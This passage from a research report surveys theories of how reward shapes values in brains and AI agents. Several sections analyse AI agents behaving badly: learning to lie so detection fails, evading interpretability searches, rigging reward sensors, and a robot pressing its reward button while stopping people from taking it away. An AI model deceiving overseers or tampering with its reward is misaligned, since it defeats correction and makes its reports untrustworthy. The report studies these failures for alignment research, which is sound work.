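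Byrnes's best evidence for the division is that the brain processes each sense twice. For a mouse, a dark shape expanding overhead usually means a bird of prey, and mice have a brainstem circuit that makes them run from it. A mouse's visual cortex may also learn to represent this shape, but genes can't connect the escape circuit to that representation because they can't specify in advance which neurons will form it. Genes can instead connect the circuit to a second, cruder visual system in a fixed place. On Byrnes's view, the brain needs both systems, though other writers have taken the duplication for clumsy design.

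The steering subsystem has no direct access to anything the cortex has learned. It can detect a sweet taste, but not debt, popularity or soy sauce. If people care about justice because of their innate rewards, something has to link those rewards to the concept of justice.

### From a spider to the word "spider"

*Neuroscience of Human Social Instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) proposes that a large set of learned predictors links innate rewards to abstract values. For example, when a spider scuttles past, a brainstem circuit detects the movement and makes the heart race. A predictor learns to forecast this reaction from activity in the cortex, correcting itself after each error. Over time, it comes to respond to cobwebs, a certain corner of the basement and the word "spider". Its output can also trigger the reaction, so a person may jump when told there is a spider behind them.

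The light in the tone-and-light example gained its value in much the same way, by predicting food. In Byrnes's model, though, the predictor can be a thought, so an innate reaction can become attached to any concept the cortex has learned.

A simple predictor could also link fear to the wrong thing. If someone is daydreaming about a pop star when a spider appears, it would learn to link the singer with fear. Byrnes suggests that this doesn't happen because the predictor learns only while the person is attending to what they see, and the spider draws their attention away from the daydream before that learning starts.

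In the full model, hundreds or thousands of predictors assess every thought. One may predict a sweet taste, and another may predict tears. The steering subsystem combines these predictions with its own information about hunger or pain and marks the thought as good or bad. A good thought persists and can guide action, while a bad one is replaced by another. Someone who thinks of going to the gym, and then of going to a café instead, compares the two thoughts this way. A goal such as getting out of debt needs both subsystems, because the cortex supplies the concept of debt and the steering subsystem's innate drives are ultimately why it matters.

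### How sympathy might work

Fear of spiders can start from a pattern on the retina. Sympathy is harder to explain because nobody sees another person's feelings directly, and news alone can provoke a social reaction. Byrnes gives the example of hearing from Jun that Xiu finds you cute. In the cortex, this fact is one unlabelled pattern of activity among many, yet it somehow triggers an innate response. Byrnes calls the question of how this happens the symbol grounding problem.

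His solution starts with innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking, which switch on a signal that another person is there. Predictors learn to switch on the same signal when someone merely thinks of a person. The signal then briefly turns attention away from one's own bodily sensations, so any feeling that the cortex represents at that moment probably belongs to the other person, and the steering subsystem can treat it as theirs. The other person's pleasure is rewarding if one likes them, and their pain is rewarding if one hates them.

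Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want to be liked. It responds most strongly at moments such as eye contact, when Ahmed is probably thinking about the person in front of him. A reward for Ahmed's pleasure then works as a reward for being someone Ahmed enjoys thinking about. Byrnes believes this wish for approval is central to both seeking status and following norms.

Sympathy that depends on liking is a poor basis for justice, since on its own it would lead people to favour friends and hurt enemies. The wish for approval could make up for this if the people whose approval matters admire fairness. Suppose a girl wins admiration for sharing a cake equally with a cousin she dislikes. If this happens often enough, her predictors could learn to respond to equal sharing itself, as they do to the word "spider". She might still stop sharing equally if the admiration stopped, which is the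 problem of extinction again.

Byrnes says he is less confident in the later steps of his argument. He is sure of the innate detectors and the predictors, and fairly confident about the role of attention. He calls the circuits for particular social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". The May 2026 version still has "a sketch" in its title. His earlier examples, in *Symbol Grounding & Human Social Instincts*, were meant only to show the kind of algorithm researchers should look for. As an experiment, he suggests finding the brain's innate face detector, tracing where its signals go and studying those cells one group at a time.

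His argument that moral motivation needs an innate source doesn't depend on these details. He has known a couple of people he describes as high-functioning sociopaths, who could make elaborate plans and explain correctly what honour requires, but were not motivated by honour. These cases are weak evidence about the brain, but they are a good reason not to expect an agent to become ethical just because it understands ethics.

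### The lollipop

Shard theory tries to explain values by how each reward changes a person's later thinking. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Berkeley centre where Turner then worked, uses the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward circuits, which strengthen the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to see the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then come more readily in similar situations. Pope and Turner use the term "shard" for this kind of influence, which affects decisions only in certain contexts.

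*Shard Theory: An Overview* (Udell, 2022) gives the example of a baby with a lollipop. The baby's movements are random at first, but eventually he gets the lollipop onto his tongue, and the sugar sets off an innate reward. Innate circuits can't work out what helped, so the brain needs a crude rule for what to strengthen. Udell suggests that the circuits might strengthen whatever started in the past 30 seconds. This would include reaching for a red disk, but also any kick the baby happened to make in that time.

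Repetition separates the two. When another red disk appears, the baby is more likely to reach for it, and reaching often leads to sugar again. Suppose a tendency gains 1 point when a reward follows it and loses 0.25 when none does. If reaching for lollipops succeeds 80 per cent of the time, it gains an average of 0.75 points per attempt. A kick that precedes a reward only 10 per cent of the time loses an average of 0.125. Reaching for anything red, with a success rate of 40 per cent, still gains 0.25. These invented numbers illustrate why Udell expects simple learners to acquire many likings for things that merely tend to accompany reward.

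These likings then become linked. If crying brings the lollipop close enough to reach, the reward strengthens the crying as well as the reaching. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* recounts Pope and Turner's example of a baby who learns to grab a juice pouch, then to move around until he finds it, and finally to model where it might be. A child who has got this far with lollipops has a settled preference for them. He can want one that is out of sight and look for it in the right cupboard. He wants the lollipop and need not be aiming at reward.

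A shard can respond only to things the brain already represents, and Udell thinks rewards are too rare to build those representations. He therefore adds a second kind of learning, in which the brain predicts its own sensory input, for example by guessing what lies at the edge of vision before looking there. In Byrnes's account, the cortex also learns its concepts by prediction. Both accounts therefore offer an explanation of how a liking can extend to new instances. The learner acquires the concept of a friend largely without reward, and reward then attaches a liking to that concept.

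A shard depends on context, so it is not yet an abstract value. Someone may be loyal to old schoolfriends but not at all loyal at work. According to Udell, people develop abstract values because their shards bargain with one another and may settle on a common rule.

### What genes cannot point to

Turner (2022) argues in *Human Values & Biases Are Inaccessible to the Genome* that evolution is very unlikely to have wired any abstract values directly into the brain, although that would be a simpler explanation of how people get them. He starts with an AI designer who wants an agent to value trees. The agent will probably learn a concept of a tree, but nobody can say before training which parts of the network will encode it. The designer therefore can't write a program in advance that finds the concept and counts the trees.

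The cortex learns a concept such as death during life, and different people's brains will store it differently. So genes can't specify a circuit that makes a person afraid whenever they think about death. Turner makes the same argument about thoughts of one's family, cheating on a partner and other people's status. But genes can specify circuits that respond to sensory input, because nerve cells in the retina are in predictable places, so a hardwired detector for cute faces is possible.

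Turner argues that people's concern for each other doesn't come from a circuit that genes connect to a the concept of a person at a fixed place in the brain. That explanation requires the concept to form in roughly the same place in everyone, but the brains of people blind from birth divide up their functions very differently. If concern for others depended on a circuit connected to the place where sighted people have the concept, people born blind would lack that concern, and they don't.

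The argument makes hardwired values implausible but doesn't rule them out. Turner first put the probability that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought at 4 per cent, then raised it to 8 after a conversation with another researcher. He later lowered it to 3, partly because of 1950s criticism of the idea that chicks peck by instinct. Pecking turned out to develop from movements the chick makes inside the egg. The things people value also suggest that values are learned. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (2023) notes that people treasure photographs and regional traditions, which didn't exist when their brains evolved.

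One reader objected that control circuits evolved long before the cortex. The cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, which those older circuits influence, so its concepts are tied to the circuits from the start. Thinking about an armed stranger, for instance, produces bodily fear. Turner asked for evidence that genes access abstract concepts this way. The objection does little to refute the claim about hardwiring, because it relies on learning to make the connection, but it does undermine any inference that genes barely influence which concepts come to matter.

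Byrnes and the shard theorists disagree about how sophisticated the innate reward circuits are. Udell describes the circuits as blind, responding to simple sensory cues and strengthening whatever came before. In Byrnes's model, they also receive the predictors' forecasts, so a reward can depend on what a person is thinking. Pope and Turner call the innate circuitry crude, whereas Byrnes considers it intricate, though far simpler than the desires it produces. He guesses that describing the innate reward function would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

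Their disagreement affects how designers would build artificial agents. If crude rewards are enough, a designer can concentrate on what the agent experiences and when it receives a reward, but if Byrnes is right, someone first has to work out those thousands of lines.

### Are values inherited?

The main objection to shard theory comes from behaviour genetics, the study of how much genes account for differences between people. *The Heritability of Human Values* (2022) argues that the theory revives the blank slate, the view that upbringing and culture shape most of the mind. It cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which the average heritability was 0.49 and the family environment typically had a negligible effect.

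Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. In the simplest method, researchers double the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins. If these are 0.5 and 0.25, the heritability is 0.5. This equals the correlation for identical twins, so genes account for all of their resemblance and growing up in the same home accounts for none. The 2015 figure covers physical as well as mental traits. But the critique also reports moderate heritability for the main personality traits (about 40 per cent) and for political, religious and moral attitudes.

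These findings rule out any theory in which everyone has the same innate rewards and differences in values come only from upbringing. They don't show that genes encode the values themselves. Mathematical ability is heritable too, as Turner has pointed out in reply, though evolution can hardly have prepared people for algebra. Genes could affect how the brain learns, or which experiences it finds rewarding. They could even act through the body, since someone born small and weak has more to fear from aggressive people and may learn to be more anxious.

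The critique also argues that the genome should be able to build values, since it builds hearts and retinas without having to locate anything in a finished body. This misses Turner's point, because the location of a concept depends on learning, while a heart forms in the same place whatever its owner learns.

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes goes further and argues that learning from reward should make personality heritable, because people with similar innate rewards will tend to develop similar habits and opinions, given enough time. The heritability of many traits rises between childhood and adulthood, which the critique cites as evidence against shard theory. Byrnes would expect this rise, because adults change jobs, friends and cities, and so have more chances to discover what suits them.

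The negligible effect of the family is a bigger problem for Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's suggestion, described in the previous section, that children turn a caregiver's praise into a reward of their own. If people got their lasting values this way, children who grew up together should resemble each other more than their genes explain. Byrnes gives reasons why praise might have so little effect. A parent can praise a child a few times a day, often for the wrong thing, and the child may not enjoy it. But a child who finds defiant thoughts rewarding is rewarded every time one occurs, which Byrnes imagines happening 3,000 times a day.

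However, twin studies measure differences within a population, so they can't detect the effects of what nearly every family teaches. If all parents praised honesty equally, their praise could matter enormously and still explain none of the differences between their children. Byrnes limits his claim to the ordinary range of homes, excluding severe abuse and neglect. He also accepts that some things learned early last, such as regional accents and certain phobias.

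### Learning from an old mistake

Udell admits that shard theory can't easily explain why people get better at learning from their mistakes. A man of forty may realise that a joke he made at twenty was cruel, and change even though nobody has criticised him for it. His better understanding is in the cortex, where the innate reward circuits supposedly can't access it, so it shouldn't affect what they strengthen. Udell suggests that shards might strengthen themselves or weaken their rivals by influencing what the brain practises predicting, but he concedes that this explains too little.

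This problem is central because moral growth often consists of seeing an old act under a new concept. *Is It True for Humans?* makes a related criticism from psychology, arguing that shard theory resembles conditioning and leaves out top-down influences that could make what people learn to value less dependent on context. Byrnes's model handles this problem better. The memory of the joke is a thought like any other in his model, so once the man sees the joke as cruel, his predictors can respond to the cruelty.

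Other critics have questioned how much of shard theory is new. Some thought most of its claims were true but had already appeared in work on the predictive brain and on minds made up of several agents, and they complained that the new vocabulary hid the connection. Shards also resemble options, the subtasks that reinforcement learning researchers have studied since the 1990s. Earlier discovery doesn't make shard theory a worse account of how values form, and independent agreement may even be reassuring.

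A more serious problem is the shortage of predictions. A theory that traces values to a person's history of rewards can fit almost any values, since nobody has a full record of that history. *Disentangling Shard Theory* tentatively accepts that people learn their complex values during life, but finds it hard to derive surprising, testable predictions about artificial agents from the idea of shards. It also reports Turner's remark that calling shard theory a theory may have been a mistake. Udell, who calls it a research program, thought it would probably not work out.

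### What a designer could copy

Some of people's innate drives would be easy to reproduce in a machine. Byrnes thinks any human-level AI that learns like a brain will need a curiosity drive, at least early on, and perhaps a drive that directs its attention to people and language. Newborns seem to have a built-in interest in faces and speech, and a program that recognises speech would be enough to give a machine something similar.

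Nobody knows how the brain implements social instincts, and sociopaths show that a mind can be highly capable without the usual ones. Byrnes therefore expects developers to leave these instincts out and reward agents for whatever the developers want done. For example, an agent rewarded for a rising bank balance will do useful work until it is able to hack the bank. He complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may spend only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and he also finds David Silver and Richard Sutton's treatment of the question cursory.

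The human case may not be the best guide. Pope has guessed that it provides about 60 per cent of the available evidence on how a learner's goals relate to its training signal. *Disentangling Shard Theory* agrees that more people should study the human case but expects experiments on machines to teach us more eventually. Evolution may have given the brain many small biases that are hard to reproduce in a machine.

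Designers have a great advantage over parents because they fully control the reward function. But a reward function can respond only to what it detects. In *We Need a Field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, since the agent isn't penalized for undetected lies, even though the first sounds like a good idea and the second like a bad one.

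Suppose a lie gains the agent 1, the penalty for a detected lie is 10, and the designer catches one lie in twenty. The average penalty per lie is 0.5, so lying is the better policy. Raising the penalty to 30 brings the average to 1.5, and honesty becomes the better policy. But if the agent learns to lie so well that the designer catches only one lie in fifty, the average falls to 0.6 and lying is better again. In each case, the agent learns from the reward how well the designer can detect lies.

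Many people feel guilty even about lies that nobody will ever discover. In Byrnes's model, this is possible because the thought of deceiving someone can trigger an innate reaction. An equivalent reward for a machine would have to depend on what the machine believes when it speaks, but the designer can't know in advance where the network will store that belief. Unlike the genome, the designer can search the network for it once training has begun. But if the reward then depends on what the search finds, the agent may learn to lie in ways that the search misses.

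## Is reward what an agent values, or evidence of what is valuable?

An agent that learns to lie without getting caught earns the maximum reward. It has succeeded if reward is what it values, but if reward is only evidence of what is worth doing, the agent has misread that evidence. Standard reinforcement learning can't distinguish between these interpretations, because the same number both trains the agent and defines success.

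Reward is supposed to both train the brain and be what the agent ultimately tries to achieve, but in people these two roles seem to require different things. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) calls this the puzzle of reward. Whatever trains the brain has to be simple enough for innate circuits to produce, like the response to sugar. But few people would name sugar as their ultimate goal. They are more likely to name fairness or their children's happiness, which no innate circuit can detect.

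### Innate signals

According to nativism, reward is the signal that food, sex, injury and other primary rewards trigger innately. This suits temporal-difference learning, which needs a stable number tied to identifiable events. Conditioned reinforcement explains learned rewards such as money. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin describes a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat things as valuable for the purpose of learning. The word "innate" distinguishes reward from learned values, which also drive learning, as the light did when it reinforced the lever press. For Butlin, food and some social contact are rewards, while people have to learn to value books, ice cream and particular friends.

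A life full of such rewards might be better than it sounds, because it would include knowledge and skill as well as meals. Butlin cites evidence that people find progress in learning rewarding. But if reward is a signal inside the brain, an electrode could supply it too. In experiments in the 1950s, rats pressed a lever that sent current into their own brains, in some cases for 24 hours without stopping to eat. Researchers now call it "wireheading" when any agent produces the reward signal directly instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward.

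De Font-Reaulx objects that, under nativism, science and love are only means of triggering the reward signal, and the ideal life would be spent pressing a button that triggers it. Also, most people regard compulsive scrolling as a problem, and on reflection they can sometimes stop. These objections work only against the claim that people aim at the reward signal. A chemist may have come to love chemistry because it once won her praise, without doing it for praise now. Nativism remains viable as an account of what trains the brain, although Butlin notes that people seem to have several learning systems, which may not share a reward function.

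### Reward as progress

In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield (2019) point out that a program playing Ms. Pac-Man receives its score through a dedicated input, but animals in nature have no such input. The taste of an apple is one more sensation, and the animal has to work out its value. The paper proposes that animals compute reward themselves from their distance to a set of goals. Older theories explained hunger and thirst this way, with a set point for each need. The paper suggests that people also learn set points for things like financial stability and moral worth.

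If x₁, x₂ and so on are the current levels of the needs, and x₁\*, x₂\* and so on are their set points, the distance is

d = (|x₁ − x₁\*|ᵏ + |x₂ − x₂\*|ᵏ + …)^(1/k)

and the reward for an action is the amount by which d shrinks. Take k as 2, and suppose someone is 3 units short of food and 4 short of water, which puts them at a distance of 5. A unit of water reduces this to about 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. A unit of food reduces it to about 4.47, for a reward of only 0.53. Without discounting, a day's rewards add up to the morning's distance minus the evening's, so nobody can profit by going hungry in order to enjoy eating. Potential-based bonuses cancel around a loop for the same reason.

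*A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) defines reward more broadly, as a signal of how well the agent is doing at its current goal. The paper cites evidence that goals change what people find rewarding. For example, marathon runners' satisfaction depends on the target time they had set themselves, and people can learn from an outcome they have never seen before if it fits their goal.

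Some of the evidence is ambiguous. In one experiment by Juechems and colleagues, players stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money according to whichever animal they had fewer of, so two lions and six elephants earned 2. The players gave about equal weight to the size of an offer and to the imbalance in their zoo, and activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how far each choice corrected the imbalance. But players earned more by balancing their zoo, so a player who cared only about money would also have tried to correct the imbalance. A 1997 study of taxi drivers, which Juechems and Summerfield cite, provides better evidence. The drivers tended to go home once they had earned a fixed sum, even on days when customers were plentiful.

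The main objection to the goal-based view is that it is circular, because it explains reward by goals while reinforcement learning explains goals by reward. De Font-Reaulx presents this as a regress: acquiring a new ultimate goal seems to be a kind of learning, and learning already requires something to aim at. An innate set point would stop the regress, but then the most basic goals would be innate, as nativists claim. Juechems and Summerfield admit that they don't know how people compute their goals, but suggest that complex goals grow out of simple needs and that others come from friends and advertising. Molinaro and Collins accept the circularity and think it may explain addiction, since a drug boosts reward, which raises the value of the goal of getting the drug. This shows how an existing goal can become entrenched, but not how people first come to care about something like fairness.

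### Reward as a cause of habits of thought

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, denies that reward has to be a goal at all. This is the idea behind shard theory's lollipop example, applied to artificial agents. REINFORCE, one of the algorithms Turner has in mind, changes a network's weights w after each action by

w ← w + α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

where G is the return that followed the action, and the last term is the direction of change that makes action a more likely in state s. G sets the size and sign of the change. Nothing in the update requires the network to represent reward, let alone want it.

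Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. The presses strengthen whatever computations led the robot to recognise and pick up rubbish. Later the robot works out what the button does. Turner asks why it should then want to press the button itself, since its training never strengthened a decision aimed at getting the button pressed. The robot might even avoid the button, because it could foresee that pressing it would turn it into a robot that presses the button and leaves rubbish on the floor.

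Textbook theorems seem to contradict this, since they guarantee that certain algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that the guarantees assume the agent tries every action. If the guarantees applied to people, anyone would eventually travel any distance for cocaine. A robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

An agent selected for high reward does not necessarily want reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training selects equally for agents that want reward, agents that want to reach the goal and agents that want red things.

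Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, objected in the discussion of the essay that this equality breaks down when the reward is imperfect. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good work. An agent that always does the task properly earns the reward 95 per cent of the time, while one that works out what the grader will accept can earn it every time. Continued training should favour the second agent. Byrnes answered that an agent may come to want the finished task before task and reward diverge, and by the time they do, it may understand its situation well enough to avoid experiences that would change its mind. He still would have softened Turner's claim to say that agents won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward.

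Even Turner limits his claim. In a note added in 2023, he restricts the essay to methods like REINFORCE that adjust a policy directly, without planning through a model of the world. He also accepts that AIXI, the ideal agent described earlier, maximises reward by design. A reader commenting on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* added that programs like AlphaGo contain a search component that does so too. Within these limits, Turner makes a good argument that training an agent on reward doesn't guarantee that it will want reward. Experiments are needed to find out how often agents trained this way do want it, and a later part of this report covers the experiments on language models.

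### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's own answer, evidentialism, is that the reward signal trains the agent, but the agent aims at a hidden quantity, which de Font-Reaulx calls basic value. The signal is evidence about basic value, much as the pattern of light on the retina is evidence about what we see, such as how far away an object is, and is not itself what we see.

This would explain how people can change what they want without receiving any reward. Someone who wants a doughnut may read that it contains 600 calories and want it less. In ordinary temporal-difference learning, the doughnut's value would change only after the learner encountered it again.

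Formally, the agent faces a Markov decision process with one addition, a hidden parameter θ that fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of each step. The agent never observes θ. After each step it receives an observation o, which may be a reward signal, and updates its belief b(θ) by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) ∝ P(o | s, a, s′, θ) · b(θ)

After each observation, the agent gives more weight to the hypotheses that made the observation likely and less to the others. It estimates a state's value by averaging over the hypotheses, weighted by its belief in each. A standard decision process is the special case in which the signal is itself the basic value.

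If the true parameter is among the hypotheses and the evidence doesn't systematically mislead, the agent's beliefs settle on the truth. The agent needn't even calculate with probabilities. An ordinary temporal-difference learner can treat o as if it were the reward, and its estimates will still approach the true values, provided that it stores them in a table and that the signal is unbiased:

E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ(s, a, s′)

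for the true θ. The signal may be wrong on any one occasion as long as it is right on average.

### When sugar stands in for health

De Font-Reaulx gives one case in which this fails, where healthy eating matters but the signal responds to sugar. Suppose a bowl of lentils has a basic value of 1 and a doughnut has a basic value of −1, but the agent's tongue returns an average of 0.1 for lentils and 0.9 for doughnuts. If each meal is a complete episode, the agent's estimates will approach 0.1 and 0.9. It will prefer doughnuts, and further meals will only make the estimates more precise. Noise alone would not have caused this error. If the tongue had returned 0 for half the bowls of lentils and 2 for the rest, the estimate would have approached the correct value of 1.

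A Bayesian agent can make the same mistake. Suppose it starts out 90 per cent confident that health is what matters, with the remaining 10 per cent on sweetness. It believes that a doughnut will produce a pleasant signal with probability 0.9 if sweetness matters, but only 0.2 if health does. Each pleasant signal from a doughnut then multiplies the odds in favour of sweetness by 4.5. The agent's belief in sweetness rises to 33 per cent after one such signal, 69 per cent after two and 91 per cent after three.

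Now suppose the agent knows that its tongue responds to sugar whether or not sugar is good for it. The probability of a pleasant signal is then 0.9 under both hypotheses, so eating more doughnuts won't change the agent's beliefs about which is true. Its model of where the signal comes from protects it from being misled. But it can't learn that model from the signal alone, because a tongue that responds to basic value in a world where sweetness matters produces the same data as a tongue that only detects sugar.

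Anyone who calls the signal misleading has to say what it misleads the agent about. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as whatever quantity moves an agent in proportion to its size, and doesn't claim that anything in the world corresponds to it. An imaginary man named Kurt can organise his life around holiness even if nothing is holy. Defining value this way may be enough to explain Kurt's behaviour, but the convergence results require a true θ for the estimates to approach, and there may not be one in Kurt's case.

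Wentworth and Lorell propose a definition of the hidden quantity in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024). People can learn facts about Harry Potter although he doesn't exist, because the books and films fit together as descriptions of one boy. Similarly, they argue, a person has values to the extent that the reward signals in that person's brain can be described briefly as the output of one consistent valuation. This definition makes it harder to call the sugar case a failure, because if sweetness gives the shortest description of a lifetime of signals, then the person values sweetness. The designer of an artificial agent can avoid this difficulty by stipulating that the hidden quantity is what the agent's users want.

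### An agent that fakes its evidence

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, showed that treating reward as evidence of value is not enough to keep an agent from wireheading. The evidential view can seem sufficient because tampering with evidence doesn't help anyone learn, just as painting a tree on your glasses doesn't help you learn how far away a tree is. De Font-Reaulx later concluded that this view does remove the temptation to wirehead for rational agents.

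Their example is a chess program that receives 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A sufficiently clever program will realise that it could rig its sensor to report 1 all the time. In their model, a judge sees the state s and gives it the reward u(s), where u is the true utility function, which assigns a number to every state. The agent sees only r, the number its sensor reports. It has two sets of beliefs:

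- B(r | s) is its forecast of what the sensor will report in state s.
- C(u) is its degree of belief that u is the true utility function, and C(r | s) is its total belief in the utility functions that assign r to s.

The agent uses each report to update C, and scores an action a by

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

summed over all states, reports and utility functions. This agent pursues utility and treats reward purely as evidence. Yet V(a) always equals the expected reward, because after seeing r in state s the agent believes only in utility functions that give s the value r. It therefore tampers whenever an ordinary reward maximiser would.

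Suppose the program can either reach a neutral position or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that gives these outcomes 0 and −1, and probability 1/3 to a perverse one that gives them 0 and 1. If it loses on purpose and rigs the sensor to report 1, only the perverse function will fit the report, and the program will become certain that losing was good. It therefore scores this plan at 1 and the neutral position at 0, so it chooses to lose in order to acquire a belief that is easier to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter point out that agents that infer values from people's actions have the same incentive.

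Their remedy restricts the actions the agent may consider. It may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every report r and every state s the action might lead to. What the agent expects its sensor to report has to match what its beliefs about utility would lead it to expect. After an honest loss, the program expects −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. With a rigged sensor, it expects 1 for certain, so the rule forbids the rigging. The designer doesn't have to list the ways of tampering or find where the program's network represents the state of its sensor.

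Under this rule the agent can't expect an action to push its beliefs in any particular direction. Averaged over the reports it expects, its belief in each utility function after the action equals its belief before. This leads to the main result, that the score of every permitted action reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The formula no longer includes reward. Losing now scores 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from the report it receives. In Everitt and Hutter's example, you should learn whether there is milk in the fridge by seeing it, not by deciding to look.

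The same property solves a less obvious problem. An agent designed to maximise its current best guess about utility at each step would have a reason to avoid learning, because learning might lead its future self to pursue something else.

They tested the rule in a world with 20 states, one for each combination of five situations and four sensor conditions: honest, inverted, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. The agent could go straight to any state. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The restricted agent formed its beliefs about ten possible utility functions from two states where the sensor was known to be honest. Under most settings, the rule then allowed it to choose only states with an honest sensor. The experimenters gave both agents accurate forecasts of what each sensor would report, so the test confirms the algebra but doesn't show that an agent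 could learn such forecasts itself.

The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It assumes that the agent has at least one permitted action and that B and C agree wherever the sensor is accurate. The rule also permits some tampering. For example, an agent that thought rewards of 1 and −1 equally likely could swap them in its sensor, and would then learn the opposite of the truth. Everitt and Hutter answer that the agent would have no incentive to do so, and they assume that agents don't tamper by accident.

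De Font-Reaulx's rational agent would not need the rule if its model described how the signal behaves under every kind of tampering, because it would then know that a tampered signal is worthless as evidence. Everitt and Hutter consider this design but fear that nobody could specify such a model in most settings.

### What happens when the agent finds the button

Suppose the rubbish-collecting robot discovers a button that triggers its own reward. If it aims at the signal, it will press the button and perhaps stop anyone from taking it away. On the goal-based view, a false reward shouldn't satisfy the robot, because the rubbish is still on the floor. But the robot computes its distance to the goal from its own representation of the room. If it can alter that representation, it can produce the reward by convincing itself that the room is clean.

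Turner would expect the robot's history to matter more than its knowledge. A robot that has only read about the button has no habit of pressing it, while one that hits it by accident early in training will press it more. He therefore advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do. An evidentialist would expect knowledge to be decisive, because a robot that knows the button caused the signal should discount the signal, as people discount an optical illusion.

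People partly fit both expectations. Nobody gets addicted to cocaine by reading about it, as Turner's account implies, and many people refuse the drug because they know what it does. But addicts often know that the drug is misleading them and want it anyway. An evidentialist could reply that illusions also persist after people know they are illusions. A brain that learned partly by Bayesian inference and partly by temporal-difference updates would behave this way, because temporal-difference updates cannot discount a signal whose source is known.

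Wentworth and Lorell compare the false signal from a drug rush to a fault in a television. When half the screen turns blue, viewers conclude that the set is broken, not that the object on the screen has changed. Byrnes replied that some people call the same drug awesome and plan to take it again. He thinks that whether someone calls the rush a malfunction or a discovery depends on how appealing they find the thought of themselves taking the drug, so the judgement comes from their existing values and can't independently check them.

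### Where the prior comes from

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a degree of belief in each hypothesis before it sees any evidence. It can't learn from reward a value that isn't among those hypotheses, or distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same rewards. Suppose an agent gives equal belief to "honesty is good" and "not getting caught is good", and its designer penalises only the lies he detects. If the agent assumes that any lie that goes unpenalised was acceptable, it will come to favour the second hypothesis. If it knows that the designer misses some lies, both hypotheses predict the same penalties, so its beliefs will stay equal however many conversations it has, and it could favour honesty only if its prior had done so from the start.

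Everitt and Hutter leave the choice of prior open. They show that a designer can calculate one from the agent's forecasts in states where the sensor is certain to be accurate. With n possible utility functions and m possible rewards, this takes at least n/m such states, and two were enough for ten functions and seven rewards. But the calculation recovers beliefs about utility that the forecasts already contain, and someone still has to choose the possible functions. Everitt and Hutter also mention priors that favour simple functions, but a function that rewards never getting caught may be as simple as one that rewards honesty.

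De Font-Reaulx's *The Pursuit of Value* suggests that evolution has tuned the human mind to interpret its signals in ways that steer people towards what is good for them. This is plausible for food and danger, but it is harder to see how evolution could have given people a prior in favour of honesty if Turner is right that genes can't locate learned concepts in the brain. Evolution could still have favoured certain ways of generalising, or made some experiences more likely to attract attention. Evidentialism explains how an agent could come to value honesty after a few rewards, but it assumes that the agent already has the concept and is ready to prefer it to the alternatives.

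## How do many particular likings become one general value?

Suppose a girl earns praise for admitting to her mother that she broke a cup, and later for admitting to her teacher that she lost a book. The praise can strengthen both habits without giving her a liking for honesty. The step from such habits to a general value is an assumption of evidentialism, but most accounts of it are arguments rather than findings. The most direct experiment used cartoon characters that liked fruit.

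### Concepts with a feeling attached

Economists usually describe what people value by their preferences. They treat a preference as a function from the state of a person and the world to a choice, so an observer can record it without knowing the reasons behind it. Sotala (2016) argues in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that this leaves out too much. In one test, psychologists offered children a tray of five treats and a tray of two, and gave them whichever tray they did not point at. Three-year-olds often pointed at the five treats even though they understood the rule. An observer who looked only at their choices would conclude that they preferred fewer treats.

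Sotala defines human values as concepts that abstract over situations in which a person has received rewards. The person comes to value the concept, and the situations it covers, for their own sake. He suggests that the brain stores its value function partly as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that accompanies a thought. This feeling varies with context. Rats normally dislike an intensely salty taste, but when they are short of salt, they start to want it even before tasting it in that condition.

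The definition includes concepts because a learner has to treat similar situations alike. If four situations each lead to the same reward, a learner with a concept that covers all four doesn't have to work out the value of each separately. As support, Sotala cites a neural network that DeepMind trained to play Atari games. In Space Invaders, the network gave similar internal representations to some screens that looked different but had similar values, and different representations to screens that looked alike but differed in value. Human emotions also group dissimilar things. Losing a first love and losing a treasured toy can both cause sadness because the person judges each to be a loss.

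Unlike a preference, a value of this kind has an internal structure, so it can change and extend to new cases. But many concepts cover the same rewarded situations, and the definition doesn't determine which one the person will form. The Atari network is also a doubtful model for moral concepts, because a network that groups situations by expected reward would put a lie next to a true statement that brought a similar reward. Sotala acknowledges that his framework is not yet specific enough to yield new predictions.

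### Learning what to ignore

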